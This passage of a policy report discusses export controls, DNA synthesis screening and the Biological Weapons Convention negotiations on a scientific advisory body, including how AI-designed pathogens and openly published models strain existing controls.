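Ordinary sales can be hard to judge too. Kanetake recalls that in January 2012 Britain licensed the export of two chemicals to Syria, one of them a toothpaste ingredient that can also be used to make nerve agent. Officials saw no grounds for refusal. After the sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013, newspapers blamed the governments that had allowed such exports, although no credible evidence linked those chemicals to the attack.

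Buyers who intend harm may hide behind front companies or alter their paperwork, such as by deleting a clause that forbids resale. Bauer's 2020 essay mentions blockchain as a possible aid to export control. Her SIPRI colleagues Brockmann and Héau (2025) examine the idea closely in *Use Cases for Emerging Technologies to Strengthen Export Controls on Biological Items*. They suggest that exporters could file buyers' end-use statements on a restricted blockchain, where any later change would leave a trace, but concede that this could not stop a buyer from submitting a false statement. Interest has also declined since a shipping platform from Maersk and IBM failed for lack of support.

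Brockmann and Héau see more momentum behind AI. A language model trained on past applications could make a first check of whether an exporter has classified an item correctly, and an official would then decide. South Korea already uses an AI system for the initial sorting of items for nuclear plants. Such tools could save time in understaffed offices, though exporters might use AI to write misleading descriptions that pass the check. Better sorting would also reveal little about what a customer plans to do with a correctly described machine.

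### Catch-all controls for autonomous weapons

Despite these difficulties, Bauer proposes in the 2020 essay that other areas of arms control borrow the catch-all idea. She suggests that governments might agree on similar controls for autonomous weapons that are beyond any human control. A company selling cameras and image-recognition software would normally need no licence, but would need one if it learned that the buyer was building such a weapon.

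The comparison with biology is imperfect. BWC members have agreed that biological weapons are illegal, so licensing officers know which use to prevent, but governments have no such agreement on autonomous weapons and still dispute what human control requires. Brockmann proposes that states set out more clearly which uses of AI should trigger controls, and gives fully autonomous weapons as an example. Individual countries could do this without waiting for a treaty, although buyers might turn to suppliers elsewhere. Enforcement would also be difficult, since a buyer could change the software after delivery to remove the step at which a human approves an attack.

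The EU has at least set a precedent for extending catch-all controls beyond weapons. Bauer noted in 2020 that it had discussed a catch-all control for human rights abuses but had not agreed on one. Its 2021 regulation introduced one for surveillance technology.

### Openly published models and China's draft

Export controls are weakest against AI models that anyone can download. Brockmann writes that controls cannot cover every transfer of widely useful data and models without seriously disrupting AI development and trade. He suggests adding specific sensitive systems, such as facial recognition, to control lists and giving clearer guidance on when a model counts as "specially designed" or "required". These changes would help control models that companies sell privately but would do little about those already online.

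The bird flu case suggests one possible way round the exemption. The Dutch government treated Fouchier's results as controlled until he published them. A government could likewise argue that a developer needs a licence before first releasing the weights of a model trained on a listed pathogen. It would have to show that the weights met the "required" or "specially designed" test, and it would face the same objections from scientists. It would also have to act before the release, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

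China's draft export controls would exempt such models. The draft, published on 16 October 2026, would add 40 technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI and five in biomedicine, according to the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would ban the export of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data. It would also restrict running certain models abroad, but would leave out technology already public through open-source releases or papers and simplify licensing for other open-source exports, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports.

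The draft also leaves out access through programming interfaces, which lets a foreign customer use a model that stays on the developer's computers. For biological risk, this omission matters less than the open-source exemption. A developer who runs the model can watch for suspicious requests and block an account, as Anthropic did, but nobody can do that for a downloaded copy. Access through an interface could still help a person seeking a weapon, who needs only the model's answers.

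China's stated aims include keeping core technology at home, and some European controls now have a similar motive. Héau notes that when the Netherlands restricted exports of advanced chip-making equipment, it cited both national security and the need to preserve its technological lead. This could make Bauer's outreach harder. Scientists who would accept a licence requirement meant to prevent biological weapons may be less willing to cooperate if they think its real purpose is to hold back a competitor.

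### Screening DNA orders

Suppliers of synthetic DNA can check some things that border officials cannot, because they turn digital sequences into physical material and can examine an order before anything dangerous exists. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, agreed to screen both sequences and customers and to review doubtful cases individually. When *Bio Plus X* appeared, its members accounted for about 80 per cent of the commercial market. Brockmann and colleagues wanted to extend such screening to the rest of the industry and to similar biotechnology companies, to reduce risk without many new export controls. They acknowledged that screening was expensive for small firms, and that complicated supply chains made it hard to identify the final user or connect related orders.

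Customers can avoid voluntary screening by going to a company that does not do it. The European Biotech Act, which the Commission proposed in December 2025, would make screening compulsory for every supplier selling synthetic genetic material in the EU. Miranda Smith writes in SIPRI's *Combating new bioweapon risks* (2026) that these would be the first binding rules of this kind for a whole market. To show why they are needed, she cites a Canadian team that rebuilt the horsepox virus in 2017 from DNA it had ordered commercially, although the work took specialist expertise and a suitable laboratory.

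The act would also cover orders within the EU, where most dual-use goods move without a licence. Most of the proposal is about making European biotechnology more competitive. Members of the European Parliament had submitted thousands of amendments by July 2026. In September the aim was to vote in December, though Smith warned that the vote could be delayed.

Even compulsory screening works best against known pathogens. A supplier would find it harder to judge an order for a sequence unlike anything in its databases, and AI design tools are likely to make such orders more common.

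## Keeping the Biological Weapons Convention up to date with science

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no list of banned agents, so at least on paper it avoids the problem of unfamiliar sequences. It bans microbes, toxins and other biological agents that "have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", along with equipment designed to deliver them for hostile purposes. A government may keep anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but it breaks the treaty if it keeps them for an attack or keeps far more than any vaccine test could need.

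Arms controllers call this rule the general-purpose criterion. *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), one of Richard Guthrie's reports from BWC meetings, points out that it covers even undiscovered pathogens. A virus newly designed with an AI program therefore falls under the ban on the same terms as smallpox, and members do not have to amend the convention first.

Governments cannot directly observe the purpose of another country's biological work, so they have to infer it from quantities, equipment and behaviour. This requires up-to-date technical knowledge. Suppose a government says it grows 500 litres of a bacterium a month to make 500,000 doses of vaccine. If each litre yields 1,000 doses, the explanation fits. If a new technique yields 10,000 doses a litre, the plant needs only 50 litres, and the other 450 look suspicious. The law is the same in both cases,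 but a diplomat who did not know about the technique would not notice the excess.

Brockmann and colleagues note in *Bio Plus X* that the convention prohibits developing biological weapons but is much vaguer about research. A military laboratory might use AI to predict which mutations would help a virus evade a vaccine, so that it can prepare a better vaccine. A rival could easily mistake this for the first stage of developing a weapon. *Bio Plus X* suggested that the convention's members look for new ways to build trust over such defensive work.

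### What members had to go on in 2019

BWC members hold a review conference about every five years. Before 2012 they had set up only one group to examine new technology, in 1992–93, as part of a study of verification. From 2012 they discussed science more regularly, but the method was weak. Any government could submit a paper, and national experts discussed the papers at short meetings. Brockmann and colleagues found that the same few governments wrote the papers and did much of the talking. Documents often arrived late, and scientists and companies contributed mostly at side events and poster sessions. Members had considered cloud laboratories and drones, for example, without producing any concrete guidance.

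Later figures support this account. Between the 2016 and 2022 review conferences, only twelve countries and the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries, submitted papers on science or scientific advice, although the convention has more than 180 members. The count comes from *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Forman, Stevance and Popovici, 2025), written for the International Science Council, a worldwide federation of scientific bodies.

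The convention was also short of money, and in 2018 so many members were behind with their dues that the annual meeting had to be shortened. Its permanent staff, the Implementation Support Unit, consisted of three people, and their specific tasks did not include reviewing science. Even if more governments had sent papers, there would probably not have been time to discuss them.

*Bio Plus X* compared this with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. The OPCW has a Scientific Advisory Board of 25 experts, who serve as individuals, not as government representatives. The board reports regularly, answers requests for advice and can set up temporary groups when it lacks expertise. It also prepares a larger report for each review conference, held every five years. The BWC had no such board. The comparison is limited because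 the OPCW also has inspectors and laboratories that can act on good advice, while a BWC board would advise governments, each of which could ignore it.

Bauer's complaint that treaties and ministries are divided in ways that technology is not also applies to the Biological Weapons Convention. Brockmann and colleagues attributed the lack of talks about convergence largely to mandates. A delegate at a biological weapons meeting can say that AI or 3D printing belongs in another forum, and by 2019 no member had submitted a paper on 3D printing. Some of the discussion took place instead at an informal conference that Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory had held every two years since 2014.

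### Proposals for Geneva and for national capitals

As its main remedy, *Bio Plus X* proposed a scientific advisory board modelled on the OPCW's. Its members would come from many fields besides biotechnology. They would review advances regularly and, if governments asked, suggest how to respond.

Brockmann and colleagues also proposed changes to how BWC meetings work. Members decide by consensus, so one government can keep an idea out of a report even if everyone else supports it. They wanted reports to emphasize what everyone had agreed on but also record proposals that had failed. A good idea would then stay on record for the next meeting, although governments might also use the reports to repeat fixed positions. They also wanted members to be able to take some decisions between review conferences. Otherwise, members might take four years to respond to a discovery made a year after a conference.

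Each government could create a national "Biology Plus X" working group of officials from the ministries responsible for foreign affairs, the economy, health, science and education, and from the authorities that license exports and enforce the rules. For example, the group might have to respond if a university team announced an AI model that designs viruses to kill drug-resistant bacteria and planned to put it online the next month.

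The science official finds out what the team has built and how much its success depended on laboratory skill. The health official explains how badly hospitals need the treatment and asks whether the model could also design viruses that infect people. The licensing officer checks whether the model needs an export licence and warns that a licence will be of little use once anyone can download it. A colleague from enforcement says what evidence a later investigation would need. The economics official knows which companies are waiting for the model, and the education official learns that the programmers have had no biosecurity training.

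Together they might ask the team to delay the release while specialists test the model on the question about human infection. The foreign ministry would then write up the case for the next BWC meeting. Without the group, the licensing officer might have heard about the model only after its release.

The proposed membership leaves out defence ministries, which often run the biodefence work that other countries distrust, and agriculture ministries, although the study identifies attacks on crops and livestock as a threat. Small countries may also struggle to staff such a group. At the August 2026 talks, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), some delegations had only one person available most of the time. These countries would gain most from an international body that did some of the work for them.

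### Who should review the science?

BWC members broadly agree that they need some kind of scientific body, but disagree about who should sit on it, whether it must reach consensus and what other reforms should come with it.

The argument for a small independent panel is that 25 scientists could write a report without negotiating its text, as 180 delegations would. Forman and colleagues argue that governments pay more attention to advisers they regard as credible, and that credibility depends on expertise and independence from politics. *Bio Plus X* took a similar view when it presented the OPCW board as a model.

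But a panel of 25 leaves out most countries, and governments may distrust advice that their own scientists had no part in. Countries with little biotechnology also have the most to learn from taking part. Forman and colleagues accept much of this and want its members to be diverse in geography and gender.

The draft under negotiation combines the two models. A Review Group, open to scientists from every member state, would discuss developments and supply material. A Reporting Committee of up to 25 people would use that material to write reports and recommendations, and temporary groups could bring in outside specialists.

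After this compromise, delegations argued over who would fill the 25 seats. In August 2026, Niger proposed that equitable geographical representation should be an outcome of choosing the experts, not just an aim. Many delegations agreed, and the United States was the only one not to join the consensus, CBW Events reported. In February the Americans had wanted to delete every reference to geographical and gender balance. They may prefer to choose experts on merit alone, but a committee drawn mostly from a few rich countries would have trouble persuading other countries.

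Independence is also hard to guarantee when governments nominate the experts. In February 2026 many delegations wanted the chair of the new body to replace any expert who left, because an expert whom a government can replace at will looks like its representative. In August delegates provisionally agreed on wording that instead leaves the choice to the member states, meeting informally. Some delegates also worried that the draft had no penalty for hiding a conflict of interest. Guthrie, who has served on such committees, replied that damage to an expert's reputation is penalty enough.

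Some delegations want the scientists to report by consensus. One reason to do so is that, as Forman and colleagues observe, people find independent, consensus-based advice highly credible. Others, including the chair of the talks, answer that a scientific finding is not a political decision. Many supporters of consensus would accept what CBW Events calls a "some say this, some say that" report. Allowing such reports seems better than requiring strict consensus, which would let one expert, perhaps on instructions from their government, remove an inconvenient finding. Agreement among scientists is persuasive when it comes from the evidence.

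### What some governments want in return

The hardest disagreements are about other parts of the treaty, including Article X, which promises members the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Many importing countries think that export controls break this promise, and they want a way to challenge refusals. Exporting countries insist on their right to decide what might contribute to a weapon. A scientific body could make the dispute worse, because each technology it called dangerous would give exporters another reason to refuse a sale.

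Members are therefore negotiating a second body for technical cooperation alongside the scientific one. Some delegates insist that the two have equal prominence, and negotiators have reordered paragraphs so that the two texts match. India has pointed out that compulsory dues were originally to finance the cooperation fund, which now depends on voluntary contributions, a concession made in search of consensus. On export restrictions, the chair asked Cuba, which is under American sanctions, to look for wording with Australia and the Netherlands, both members of the Australia Group.

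The proposal for a scientific body is also tied to verification. Negotiations on a legally binding agreement to strengthen the BWC ended in 2001, after the United States said it could not accept any outcome. The Non-Aligned Movement has long wanted such an agreement, covering the whole convention. Governments that share this aim have reason to fear that if they approve a scientific body on its own, others will lose interest in verification. Members now agree that the next review conference should create a separate group on verification, but the United States wants it to concentrate on the ban and the duty to destroy stocks, while other countries want it to cover technical cooperation too.

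A package deal gives every government something it wants, and without one the plan for a scientific body might never have progressed this far. But the body cannot advise on AI and biology until governments also agree on sanctions and export licences.

### The negotiations from 2022 to 2026

The 2022 review conference decided to develop both bodies and created a Working Group to recommend how. The group also had to consider verification, transparency, national laws, help for countries under attack, and the convention's staff and finances. The conference gave it 15 working days a year and asked it to finish, preferably before the end of 2025.

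CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025) records that by August 2025 the group's chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, was basing his proposals for the scientific body's reporting powers on the OPCW board. That October, his draft for the BWC Working Group, *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), recommended setting up the body. It also encouraged members to watch "emerging and converging technologies" and scan for new risks, but only voluntarily and according to their national circumstances.

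Delegates failed to adopt the final report at the December 2025 session as planned, having agreed on about half the text. According to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), Iran repeatedly reopened points on which no other delegation supported it. Members scheduled an extra session for February 2026, where they settled on a Reporting Committee of up to 25 and agreed to pay for its experts from members' dues. This funding is unreliable, since unpaid dues had already shortened one BWC meeting.

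At the August session, delegates at first refused in public to accept paragraphs they had approved in private. Meyer ended the first day early, telling them to go home and think about whether they wanted to be serious. They later agreed that the scientific body would report every year, with a five-year compilation for each review conference, and that temporary groups could work for a fixed period. By the end, delegates had formally or informally agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text.

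That figure makes the talks look closer to success than they were. The unresolved issues included the role of consensus, the powers of the annual meetings and parts of the dispute over trade restrictions. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, described transfer controls as deeply contested. All agreement was also provisional, so if the full report failed, no government would have to stand by any paragraph it had accepted.

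*Bio Plus X* proposes making decisions between review conferences, but members disagree about how much power the annual meetings should have. Some want these meetings to oversee the new bodies, while others want to leave all such power with the review conferences. The 2016 conference could not agree on a work programme and left the job to the 2017 annual meeting, which adopted one. Since 2022, however, the annual meetings have done little more than schedule further meetings, because Russia objects to the way observers would take part.

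The last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reported that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged delegates to agree on the report that week. He noted that the convention still had no permanent body to assess science, no dedicated mechanism for cooperation and no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

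When that session opened, members had not adopted the scientific board that *Bio Plus X* recommended, though they had provisionally agreed on much of its design. They had not settled whether annual meetings could take real decisions or whether scientists could report disagreement. They had provisionally agreed to enlarge the support unit, but the draft left the number of new staff blank. The October 2025 draft encouraged members to share their national approaches but did not require national working groups. The idea of a board is older than *Bio Plus X*. Brockmann and colleagues cite experts who had already called for a dedicated science forum, and Forman and colleagues say members have raised the question of scientific advice throughout the convention's history.

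Even a successful session would only send recommendations to the review conference in 2027. Meyer warned in August that if that conference merely started another process, members might have to wait until the following conference, in 2032, to put the changes into effect. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic about a deal but warned that without one "the whole process risks imploding".

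In August some individual delegates were already wondering whether another forum might do more to control biological weapons. Guthrie suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of these weapons. The protocol contains no promise of technical cooperation, so its members could create a scientific panel without also negotiating a body for cooperation. But it does not ban developing or stockpiling the weapons, so a panel under it would be better placed to advise on investigating an attack than on spotting a weapons programme early.
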